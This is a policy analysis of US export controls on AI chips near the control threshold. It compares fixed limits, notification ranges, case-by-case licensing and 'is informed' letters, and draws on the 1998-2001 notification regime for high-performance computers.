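# Export Rules for AI Chips Near the Control Threshold: Fixed Limits, Notification and Case-by-Case Review

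## Export licences, chip performance measures and the ways to draw a limit

Export controls are laws that stop companies from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without their government's permission. The United States applies them to the fastest chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and most strictly to sales to China. A seller needs a licence to export chips that perform above a published level, but can usually export chips below it freely. Chips just below the level may be nearly as useful to a buyer as the restricted ones. A government can allow all sales of these chips, ask sellers to notify it before a sale, or review sales case by case. The practical effect of each option depends on how licensing normally works and how US officials calculate a chip's performance.

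### From control list to licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern US exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Congress, in the U.S. Code's *Additional authorities*, directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and BIS's *Part 750* allows each of their departments to review any licence application. Energy deals mainly with nuclear goods. BIS controls AI chips on grounds of "regional stability", which Defense and State handle, so those two departments have a closer interest in chip cases.

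Under *Part 736* of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations, a sale may go ahead without a licence unless the regulations expressly require one. To find out whether they do, the exporter has to check the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a code. AI chips have the code 3A090, which covers graphics processors (GPUs, the kind Nvidia sells) and more specialised accelerators. A company unsure of the right code can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer.

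Whether a listed chip needs a licence depends on where it is going. The entry's upper tier, 3A090.a, and lower tier, 3A090.b, both date from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). As the entry stood after the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), upper-tier chips need a licence for every destination. Lower-tier chips need one for three groups of countries, including Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. Despite the worldwide requirement for upper-tier chips, BIS has a policy of not enforcing some of the controls on other destinations. That policy does not exempt Chinese firms. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing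 Items* (2026), a seller needs a licence for any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company is located elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this to an older rule that the non-enforcement policy does not change.

A license exception lets an exporter ship a controlled item without a licence if the sale meets stated conditions. BIS allows only a few exceptions for advanced chips bound for China, and the most important for chips near the limit is Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). NAC covers lower-tier data-centre chips and some faster chips that their makers do not design or market for data centres. The seller must give BIS 25 days' notice before the first shipment.

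The data-centre chips in this position are legally on the control list, and a sale to China requires a licence, but NAC lifts that requirement for a seller who meets its conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License exceptions* likewise defines an exception as a permission for items that "otherwise would require a license". These chips are commonly called "below the threshold", and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023) described them as "gray-zone" semiconductors just below the control parameters, but they are below only the upper tier's parameters.

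If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objects to a seller's notice, the licence requirement applies again and the seller must apply for a licence, without BIS having to write a new rule. Under the bureau's *Part 740*, BIS can also suspend or revoke any exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy interests, and it can order a shipment already on its way to turn back. 3A090 does not cover a chip that also falls below the lower tier, so there is no exception to withdraw, and BIS would have to impose a new requirement to stop the sale.

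Where no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days from registration to approve the application, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to the other departments, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses this deadline counts as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides within 14 days. A department that still objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. It has five days to lodge each appeal, and the Advisory Committee and the Review Board have 11 days each to decide. The stages total 90 days, the period within which BIS must resolve an application or send it to the President.

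The actual wait can be longer because the clock may stop while BIS asks the applicant questions, checks on a buyer abroad, or waits for a foreign government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it gives the applicant a written explanation, as far as national security allows, and 20 days to respond. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

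How willing officials are to approve a licence depends on the review policy for the item and the destination. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the chip, the quantity, the buyer and the use, with no answer fixed in advance. The policy also affects whether sellers apply, even though the licence requirement is the same. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It forecast 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

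### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a data-centre chip falls under 3A090 depends on two numbers. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much calculation the chip can do, and performance density measures how much it can do for its size.

An AI model consists largely of big tables of numbers, and running or training it means multiplying those tables together. The basic step is to multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total, which engineers call a multiply-accumulate operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP as

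TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 follows an industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can usually process shorter, less precise numbers faster, so multiplying by the bit length puts different formats on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800.

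Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, shows how to get from a datasheet to a TPP. Its rated speed is 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Datasheets normally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations already, so the factor of 2 is inside the 989 and the reader should not apply it again:

989 × 16 = 15,824

Calculating from multiply-accumulates gives the same result, since 989 trillion operations are 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, and 2 × 494.5 × 16 is 15,824. This is 3.3 times the TPP of 4,800 at which a data-centre chip falls in the upper tier regardless of its size.

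BIS's rules block the obvious ways to understate a chip's TPP. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. If it contains several processing units, the seller must add them together. The speed used is the theoretical peak, which BIS takes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims for the chip, so a maker cannot advertise one speed to customers and declare another to the government. Many chips can skip some multiplications by zero. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that Nvidia's version requires at least two zeros in every group of four numbers. A datasheet figure that assumes this can be about double the ordinary, or "dense", figure. TPP uses the dense figure, which works in the seller's favour.

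Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable area in square millimetres, which includes only logic silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type found in advanced chips. Two data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 and areas of 400 and 800 square millimetres have densities of 6 and 3. Under the present figures, the first belongs in the upper tier and the second in the lower. The chips have the same TPP, but a buyer who fills 800 square millimetres with two of the smaller ones gets twice the total TPP. The density figure therefore covers small, advanced chips that a buyer could install in large numbers.

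### What the two numbers leave out

Neither number measures how fast a chip can fetch data. An AI model is usually too large to fit on the processor, so most of it sits in separate memory chips, often in the same package. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the two, in gigabytes per second. The processor sits idle while it waits for data.

The wait for memory matters most when a model is answering users. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Suppose the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes per second. One reading takes a twentieth of a second, so a single user gets at most 20 tokens a second, however high the TPP. Doubling the bandwidth would raise that limit to 40. Operators ease the constraint by answering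 many users on each pass through the weights, and some models use only part of their weights for each token. But the chip must also read a stored record of each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation does. TPP matters more while the chip processes the user's question, because it can handle many tokens of that text at once.

Training is closer to what TPP measures, because the chip processes large batches of text at once and does much more arithmetic for each byte it reads. But developers train large models on thousands of chips that must keep exchanging partial results. TPP also omits interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can exchange these results. Slow links leave fast processors idle, and they also make it slower to run models too large for one chip's memory.

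The gap between calculation speed and memory is also widening. Del Sozzo and colleagues tracked Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that 16-bit calculation speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. Over a decade, those rates multiply calculation speed by more than 120 and bandwidth by about eight. Memory therefore accounts for more of the difference between good and poor chips than it used to, and a limit on TPP alone captures less of that difference. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has begun to take account of this. Its January 2026 rule set a ceiling on memory bandwidth as well as TPP, and BIS now requires applicants under that rule to state interconnect bandwidth too.

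### Four designs

The simplest option is a fixed limit, also known as a bright-line limit, which restricts a chip based only on a published performance figure. The seller can work out whether a chip is restricted before engineers finish the design. Chips under the limit require no notice and have no cap on quantity. Other parts of the EAR still apply, including licence requirements for military buyers and particular companies, but these depend on the buyer and the intended use.

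A notification range has an upper and a lower limit. A seller needs a licence above the upper limit, can sell freely below the lower one, and must file a notice and wait in between. The current American version is the licence exception NAC. The notice includes the chip's TPP and performance density, with a datasheet or similar evidence of how the maker designs and markets it. BIS has 25 days to either confirm that the sale can use the exception or tell the seller to apply for a licence. The government learns who each buyer is before the chips ship, but it has to act within a fixed time.

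With a licence and case-by-case review, the seller cannot ship until officials approve, and they can attach conditions. Performance figures may still determine which chips are reviewed on their merits and which face a presumption of denial, as the two ceilings in the January 2026 rule do. A chip under such a ceiling still needs approval, whereas a chip under a fixed limit can ship immediately.

The last design has no published limit. BIS can tell a company in an "is informed" letter that a particular item, or a sale to a particular buyer or country, now needs a licence. It can do this even for a chip that falls below every figure on the control list. The letter binds only the company that receives it and does not change the published regulations, so a competitor can keep selling a similar chip until BIS writes to it too.

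## What fixed limits and case-by-case review each cost

Officials can either publish a limit that settles in advance which chips may be exported, or review licences sale by sale. Legal scholars call this the choice between rules and standards. Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) illustrate the usual distinction with driving laws, where a ban on exceeding 55 miles per hour is a rule and a ban on driving at "an excessive speed" is a standard. A limit on TPP is a rule, and case-by-case review is close to a standard. But a court judges a driver after the fact, whereas an exporter needs the government's answer before it ships. By the time it gets that answer, it may already have designed and manufactured the chips.

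### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared the costs of rules and standards. A government spends more to write a rule, because it has to gather the facts and fix the answer in advance. A standard costs less to write, but everyone who wants to act has to work out what it requires, and officials have to work it out again when they apply it. Because these later costs recur with each use, a rule tends to be cheaper when the same question comes up often. Kaplow added that people follow a rule more closely when they can find out more cheaply what it requires.

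Rules also produce wrong results near the threshold. A 55 mph speed limit penalizes a careful driver doing 56 on an empty road but not a reckless one doing 54 in fog. Likewise, a limit on calculation speed alone restricts a fast chip with poor memory but not a slightly slower one that serves a chatbot's users better. Lawyers call these errors overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness. They do not necessarily come from using a rule, because a law's precision is separate from the choice between a rule and a standard, a distinction Kaplow drew in 1992 and again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997). A government can write a detailed rule or apply a crude standard. BIS's limits became more detailed when it added performance density in 2023, but they were still rules.

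Kaplow assumed that the cost of complying was public knowledge. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops that assumption. Its example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold. If the regulator announces a figure at the start, it has to guess what the requirement will cost the banks. If it announces only that it will be watching capital levels, the banks choose first and the regulator learns about their costs from their choices. However, a bank that holds too much has wasted money, and one that holds too little must pay extra to catch up. Standards therefore look better when the regulator is very unsure about costs and companies can adjust cheaply. Chip makers cannot adjust cheaply, because a wrong guess means another redesign or unsaleable stock.

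The size of the companies matters too. One small bank among many can't sway the regulator, but a single large bank can deliberately hold little capital, expecting the regulator to avoid a costly late correction. The AI chip market is closer to the single-bank case. A dominant seller could build up stock of a borderline chip and then point to the losses a refusal would cause. This works only if officials take the seller's losses into account, as the regulator in the model does. BIS stopped the H20 by letter in 2025 even though this caused Nvidia heavy losses.

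A seller can also give up too much for certainty about the law. Muchmore (2016) argues in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* that legal uncertainty is less of a problem than people usually think, because regulated parties also face uncertainty about the facts and about how the law applies to them. An exporter who knows the TPP limit exactly may still not know whether a distributor in Singapore has a parent company in Beijing, or whether BIS will accept that the maker designed a chip for gaming rather than for data centres.

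### Few models, many buyers

Kaplow's reasoning about repetition leads to different conclusions for chips and for buyers. A chip has the same speed and memory whoever buys it, so officials need to study it only once. There are also few models to study. Del Sozzo and colleagues name three, the H20, L20 and L2, as the best data-centre chips Nvidia could export under the January 2025 rules. With so few, BIS could test each new chip on real AI work instead of using a formula, which would reveal differences in memory and interconnect that TPP leaves out. Sellers could no longer work out for themselves whether a chip was controlled, but they would need to ask only once per design.

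Buyers differ, so officials have to find out who owns each one, what it plans to do with the chips and whether it is likely to pass them on. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips to China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* took the count from licence records that a congressional committee published in November 2026. Two model reviews would have covered all of these chips, but reviewing the buyers meant looking at cloud companies, a search-engine company and a car maker, among others.

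Case-by-case review takes up government staff time and delays sales. BIS took 38 days on average to answer an application in 2023. By the summer of 2025, officials were telling Reuters that the backlog was the worst in more than thirty years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*. The article attributed the backlog to vacancies, the departure of experienced staff and an under-secretary who had reportedly urged officials to limit direct contact with companies. Sean Stein, president of the U.S.-China Business Council, said that Chinese customers were starting to do deals with other suppliers. A long enough delay has the same effect as a refusal, even though no official has decided against the sale.

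### Why chips gather just under a limit

Economists use the word "notch" for a point where a tiny change in a product brings a large change in how the law treats it. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, studied two American policies with notches, the Gas Guzzler Tax on cars with poor fuel economy and the mandatory fuel-economy labels. Carmakers fine-tuned their cars' ratings to just qualify for better treatment.

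Suppose a government restricts chips based only on whether their TPP is 4,800 or more. A company whose chip would otherwise reach 5,000 can give up about 4 per cent of its speed and still sell to the whole market. A company starting from Nvidia's H100, at 15,824, has to give up about 70 per cent, but even that may be profitable if the market is large. Buyers who cannot get the faster chips want the fastest one they can have, so companies have little reason to offer them anything much slower. Products therefore cluster just below 4,800, and some of them are slowed-down versions of chips far above it.

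The maker can also lower only the quantity in the formula and leave memory, software and connections between chips unchanged, or improve them. A limit on performance density stops it from making the chip very small, but gives it a reason to spread the same calculation speed over a larger area of silicon.

Companies can cluster just below a limit even when crossing it only triggers a review. American companies have to notify the antitrust agencies of mergers above a certain value, and Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the values that trigger review. These deals tended to have contract terms that left more room to assign a low value. An earlier summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021), under the same title, also mentions lower premiums. After such deals, the profit margins and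 prices of the buyers and their competitors rose, which suggests that the agencies would have wanted to see some of the mergers.

The lower edge of a notification range for chips therefore also acts as a limit, because a maker that doesn't want to wait 25 days and give BIS the buyer's name has a reason to design a chip that falls below it. The comparison with mergers is imperfect, because two companies can slightly lower the price of a deal, while a chip maker has to change the chip or at least its advertised speed. That makes avoidance more expensive for chips, but it also means that a chip designed to avoid notification is sold in quantity and has real performance.

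### When the refusal comes

How much a company will risk on a chip that needs export approval depends on the chance of refusal and on how much it has spent before it learns the decision. In an invented example, redesigning a chip for a restricted market would cost $50 million, producing the chips would cost $600 million, and selling them would bring in $1.2 billion. The chips have no other buyers, so any left unsold are worthless. If the government approves the sale, the company makes $550 million.

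Suppose first that the company asks after the redesign but before production. A refusal costs it only the $50 million. If *p* is the chance of refusal, its expected profit in millions of dollars is

550 × (1 − *p*) − 50 × *p* = 550 − 600*p*

which is above zero as long as *p* is below about 92 per cent. If the answer comes after production, a refusal costs $650 million, and the expected profit becomes

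550 × (1 − *p*) − 650 × *p* = 550 − 1,200*p*

The redesign now pays only while *p* is below about 46 per cent.

| When a refusal comes | Loss if refused | Redesign pays while the chance of refusal is below |
|---|---|---|
| Before production | $50m | 92% |
| After half the production spending | $350m | 61% |
| After production | $650m | 46% |

The timing of review therefore matters as well as its strictness. A redesign is still barely worth trying if the government refuses nine designs in ten before production, but not if it refuses half of them after production. Late refusals also deter companies from making chips that officials would have approved. A government that wants fewer borderline chips might welcome this deterrence, but it affects harmless products too, and the seller cannot tell beforehand whether its product is one of them.

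This result depends heavily on the assumption that unsold chips are worthless. If other customers would pay $600 million for the rejected stock, a refusal after production would cost only the $50 million redesign, and the break-even chance would return to 92 per cent. But a chip built for one restricted market has few other customers. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H20, L20 and L2 as designed mainly for export.

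A company's risk under a notification rule depends on when it files as well as on the length of the notice period. Twenty-five days is short, but a company that files once its chips are in the warehouse has the whole production cost at stake. An early approval does not remove the risk, since BIS can still withdraw it. Fixed limits carry a milder form of the same risk. The chance of refusal is near zero on the day an engineer checks the design, but the government may lower the limit before the chips ship.

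### Three tests for a control

The drawbacks of both approaches suggest three questions to ask of any chip control. Can a seller find out whether it may export a chip before committing money to production, and will that answer hold until delivery? Can the government check compliance? Does the control let through chips with the same military or AI value as those it blocks?

It is easy to check a chip's datasheet but hard to check what the buyer does after the sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the American controls assume that someone can verify who uses a chip after it is sold, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips. The controls currently provide none of these abilities. Case-by-case review depends on them most, because officials approve a sale based on what the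 buyer promises to do.

Judging whether the rules let through chips as valuable as those they block requires comparing the work the chips can do in the quantities buyers can obtain. Two chips on either side of a TPP limit may train a model almost equally well, and a cluster of the slower ones may make up the remaining difference.

### The best case for each design

A fixed limit applies the same rule to every maker, takes no staff time per sale, and leaves officials nothing to bargain over once they have published it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers some evidence that a well-drawn limit can work. It reports that the October 2023 definition of controlled chips "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips" and that widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds, though the smuggling points to a problem with enforcement.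 This is weaker support for fixed limits alone, because the 2023 rules also included a notification range, and Nvidia was legally selling the H20 in China after they were introduced. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) argues the opposite, that chips below the threshold remain useful enough for Chinese AI companies to get round the controls with them. It warns that the government may be tempted to keep lowering the limit until it covers every chip, at great cost to American companies.

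With a notification range, officials don't have to license every sale near the limit, and the deadline keeps sellers from waiting indefinitely. The deadline also forces a short-staffed agency to either object based on partial information or let the sale through.

Case-by-case review can consider factors that a chip's specifications don't show, such as who is buying it. The same processor may go to a hospital or to a weapons laboratory, and officials can approve one sale, refuse the other, or cap the quantity. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the January 2026 rule as a way to assess the risk of each transaction without sweeping prohibitions on safer ones. Applicants must certify that the buyer has adequate security procedures and that the sale will not leave American customers short.

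Discretion also lets a government offer chips in return for concessions, tighten licensing when relations worsen, or charge for access. The January 2026 rule largely put into law a plan President Trump had already announced on social media to sell the H200 to China, which included a 25 per cent fee for the US government. A defender would call this leverage, which a government gives up if it publishes a limit and keeps to it. But discretion also gives sellers reason to lobby over every decision, and a licence may depend more on the state of trade talks than on what the buyer could do with the chips.

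Companies also lobby over fixed limits, but they do so while officials are drafting them, and everyone can read the result. Licence decisions are normally confidential. The approvals of December 2025 to May 2026 became public only in November 2026, when Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to release them, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Reuters described such a release as unusual, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Until the release, outsiders had little way to judge whether officials had treated similar buyers alike.

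An "is informed" letter is the quickest of the four. BIS can stop a troublesome chip without drafting a rule, which would give buyers time to stockpile and which other companies might design around. This speed can hurt the seller, because the refusal may come after production is finished.

Governments can also combine these approaches by using a published limit to decide which sales officials review. BIS's rule of 19 November 2026 does this for data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set total of remote computing power to companies headquartered in China or the other arms-embargoed countries. Officials then have fewer buyers to review, but data-centre operators have a reason to stay just under the total, as chip makers do with a TPP limit.

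## Computer exports after 1998: ten days' notice for machines near the limit

The notification range for AI chips has a close precedent in American controls on high-performance computers. In the late 1990s, officials rated these machines in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a speed calculated from their specifications, much as TPP is for a chip. From February 1998 to March 2001, American sellers had to give notice before shipping machines in a set speed range to about fifty countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Government auditors counted how many notices drew objections and how many sales went ahead.

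### From the seller's judgement to a notice

In 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by the risk they posed. For tier 3, which included China, a seller needed a licence for any machine above 7,000 MTOPS, or above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or involved in spreading nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Between the two figures, the seller decided for itself whether the buyer was civilian. In September 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* that this was especially hard in China, where civilian and military buyers were difficult to tell apart.

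In 1997 it emerged that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer had obtained computers without a licence. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), describes both cases. Russia reportedly installed 16 IBM computers at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb, and agreed to move them to a commercial computing centre only after two years of negotiations. A Hong Kong distributor for Sun Microsystems allegedly sold a machine to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army, which returned it. President Clinton signed tighter controls into law on 18 November 1997, after two veto threats, as part of the defence authorization act for fiscal 1998 (Arms Control Association, *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened*, 1997).

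The law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required a seller to notify the Secretary of Commerce before exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of the five objected in writing within ten days, the seller needed a licence; otherwise, the law authorized the export. At the Defense Department, only an official of assistant secretary rank could sign an objection.

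The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) put the ten-day notice into effect on 3 February 1998. The bureau, which later became BIS, applied it to machines between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, since faster ones already needed a licence. Sellers used the licence application form, and the ten days began once the form was complete. Officials could not pause the ten days, as they could in ordinary licensing. An objection automatically turned the notice into a licence application, and the bureau could then ask for more information.

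If no agency objected, the seller could ship on the eleventh day, but it was still liable if it knew of a forbidden use. Sellers also had to give notice before exporting parts that they knew would raise an existing machine's performance above 2,000 MTOPS.

In October 1997, Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, warned that the notices "could create a bureaucratic logjam", according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. The article countered with April testimony from William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week.

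### What became of 938 notices

Both predictions were wrong. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 notices between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999, or about 16 a week. The reviewing agencies cleared 828 of them, and a seller with a complete form had an answer within eleven days. The paperwork was also light. The bureau had estimated 52.5 minutes per notice, or about 820 hours for all 938 notices, across all exporters and more than a year.

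The agencies objected to 101 notices, and the bureau sent back nine as incomplete. The table shows GAO's figures for the four countries with the most notices and for all destinations.

| Destination | Notices | Cleared | Objections | Licence approved | Licence denied | Application returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 442 | 59 | 9 | 3 | 47 |
| Israel | 95 | 82 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
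| Russia | 94 | 91 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 39 | 18 | 21 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| All destinations | 938 | 828 | 101 | 16 | 6 | 79 |

There were only six formal refusals in more than a year, but the 79 returned applications also blocked exports, because the sellers still needed licences and did not have them. In total, the process stopped 85 sales, or 9 per cent of all notices.

A sale went ahead if no agency objected within the ten days. If an agency did object, the seller had 30 days to supply missing information, often about who would use the computer remotely or service it, and the sale stopped if the seller did nothing. Some sellers withdrew because the customer had cancelled. Others replaced the machine with one below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed neither a notice nor a licence. GAO did not say how many made this switch, and Commerce had no system for tracking resubmitted applications.

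Most objections concerned the buyer. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected 59 times and the Defense Department 55 times, sometimes to the same sales. State objected 14 times, Commerce three times and Energy never, though an agency often stayed silent if another had already objected. Of the arms control agency's 39 objections to sales to China, 29 involved telecommunications companies, which its officials considered close to the army. More than half of the notices for India drew objections, mainly because of sanctions the United States had imposed after the nuclear tests of May 1998. State also objected to two sales to Chinese public security bodies because of foreign policy and human rights concerns, although Commerce disputed that the process allowed objections for those reasons.

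Nine objections involved buyers that had previously received computers without a licence. GAO took this as evidence that the notices were catching suspect buyers that sellers had missed. Commerce replied that the nine were only 2.61 per cent of earlier unlicensed exports. Neither figure shows how many of the 828 cleared sales went to buyers that officials would have wanted to stop, because officials had little time in ten days to investigate an unfamiliar company.

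### Checking machines after delivery

The 1998 act also required Commerce to check every computer above 2,000 MTOPS after it reached a tier 3 country. In the first year, sellers exported 390 such machines, and Commerce completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 per cent. China received 191, of which Commerce checked one.

China had refused such visits on grounds of sovereignty until it reached an arrangement with Commerce in June 1998, so 105 machines that arrived before then could not be checked. Another 82 arrived later but could not be checked because they lacked the Chinese government certificate that the arrangement required. Commerce did not require sellers to get one for unlicensed sales until early 1999. Three more requests for checks were still pending.

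Commerce reported that all 104 completed checks were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the machine and noticed nothing inconsistent with the licence or exception. Inspectors recorded the machine's serial number, location, security arrangements and who had remote access, but a visit could not determine what the computer had calculated during the rest of the year. In a check that Commerce had not yet completed, officials found that a distributor had apparently resold two machines to a military user.

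Commerce complained that these visits took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce could not name a case in which the visits had taken staff from an investigation. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, however, a Commerce official testified in January 2002 that the backlog had reached about 700 inspections, some of them for machines that were by then too slow to be controlled.

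### How often the limits rose

Congress had set the notice level at 2,000 MTOPS in the act but allowed the President to raise it after submitting a report to Congress. The report had to cover the availability of faster machines from other countries, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. A new notice level took effect only after a waiting period, initially six months, but the President could raise the licence limit for civilian buyers immediately.

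The table lists each change for tier 3. It uses figures from GAO, McLoughlin and Fergusson and the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002).

| Announced | Licence needed above (civilian buyers) | Notice needed above | New notice level in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS (added by the 1998 act) | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | Early 2000 |
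| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | No notices required | |

From August 2000, the licence limit was the same for military and civilian buyers, but computers of any speed still needed a licence if they were for use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

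These increases followed the market for ordinary computers. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so a single processor exceeded the original notice level. The administration expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so it set the limit slightly above them, at 28,000. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, and the faster ones would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

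Commerce argued that the limit should sit just above what risky buyers could get from suppliers outside the United States. On that view, a lower limit would lose American companies sales without keeping such computers from those buyers. The 1998 act required more than this comparison, since a computer that is easy to buy elsewhere can still be useful for designing weapons. The administration and GAO disagreed mainly about whether the President had to examine those uses before raising the limit.

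GAO repeatedly found the President's reports inadequate. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* concluded that the July 1999 report did not fully meet the law's requirements. The August 2000 report covered 22 military uses, whereas a 1998 study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of these, 47 had run at between 20,000 and 28,000, the range that the new limit released. Defense officials told GAO that they had relied on the 1998 study because they lacked resources, and had chosen three of its ten categories. Some of the listed uses may not have needed so fast a machine, since MTOPS is only a rough guide to what a program requires.

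The justification for 190,000 MTOPS was weaker still. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the review began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The President's report named ten companies as producers of 32-processor machines that would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys made one. Others said there was no software or market for such powerful machines. Commerce could have formally studied foreign availability, but officials said they had not because industry had made its case informally.

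### What clusters did to the speed figure

The limits applied to individual machines, but buyers could link many smaller ones into a cluster to work on a single problem. A Commerce advisory committee reported in May 1999 that builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed this in February 2000. This speed was two and a half times the limit announced in August 2000. Twenty processors of 3,500 MTOPS add up to 70,000, although the official formula did not always use simple addition. Sellers did not have to notify anyone about such processors once the notice level had passed their speed, and nothing limited how many a customer could buy.

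MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's performance. Officials and industry representatives told GAO in 2000 that it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and, like TPP, left out memory speed and interconnections. Specialists at a 1997 meeting found that the performance of delivered systems varied by a factor of two relative to their MTOPS ratings. A machine rated at 5,000 could therefore outperform one rated at 7,000, even though only the second was at the licence limit.

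The advisory committee considered replacements. Counting processors would have been simpler, and the limit would not have needed revising with each new generation, but specialists disagreed on what counted as a processor. A standard test called Linpack measured actual performance, but its results changed with the operating system, and some industry representatives thought designers would find ways around any test. None of the options dealt with clusters. In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, adopted a new measure called adjusted peak performance, which was still a theoretical peak speed. The United States was using it by June 2006.

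Specialists disagreed about how far clusters undermined the controls. Los Alamos National Laboratory officials told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. But in 2002 the State Department told GAO that clustering had made high-performance computers impossible to control, regardless of the faults in the President's report.

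GAO's emphasis shifted. In 2000 it called the controls ineffective because countries could build clusters, while in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would let them buy machines they had struggled to build. Both claims can be true if clusters serve some military programs well and others badly. In that case, setting a speed limit requires evidence about particular uses, which the President's reports mostly lacked.

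### Complaints from both sides, and the end of the notices

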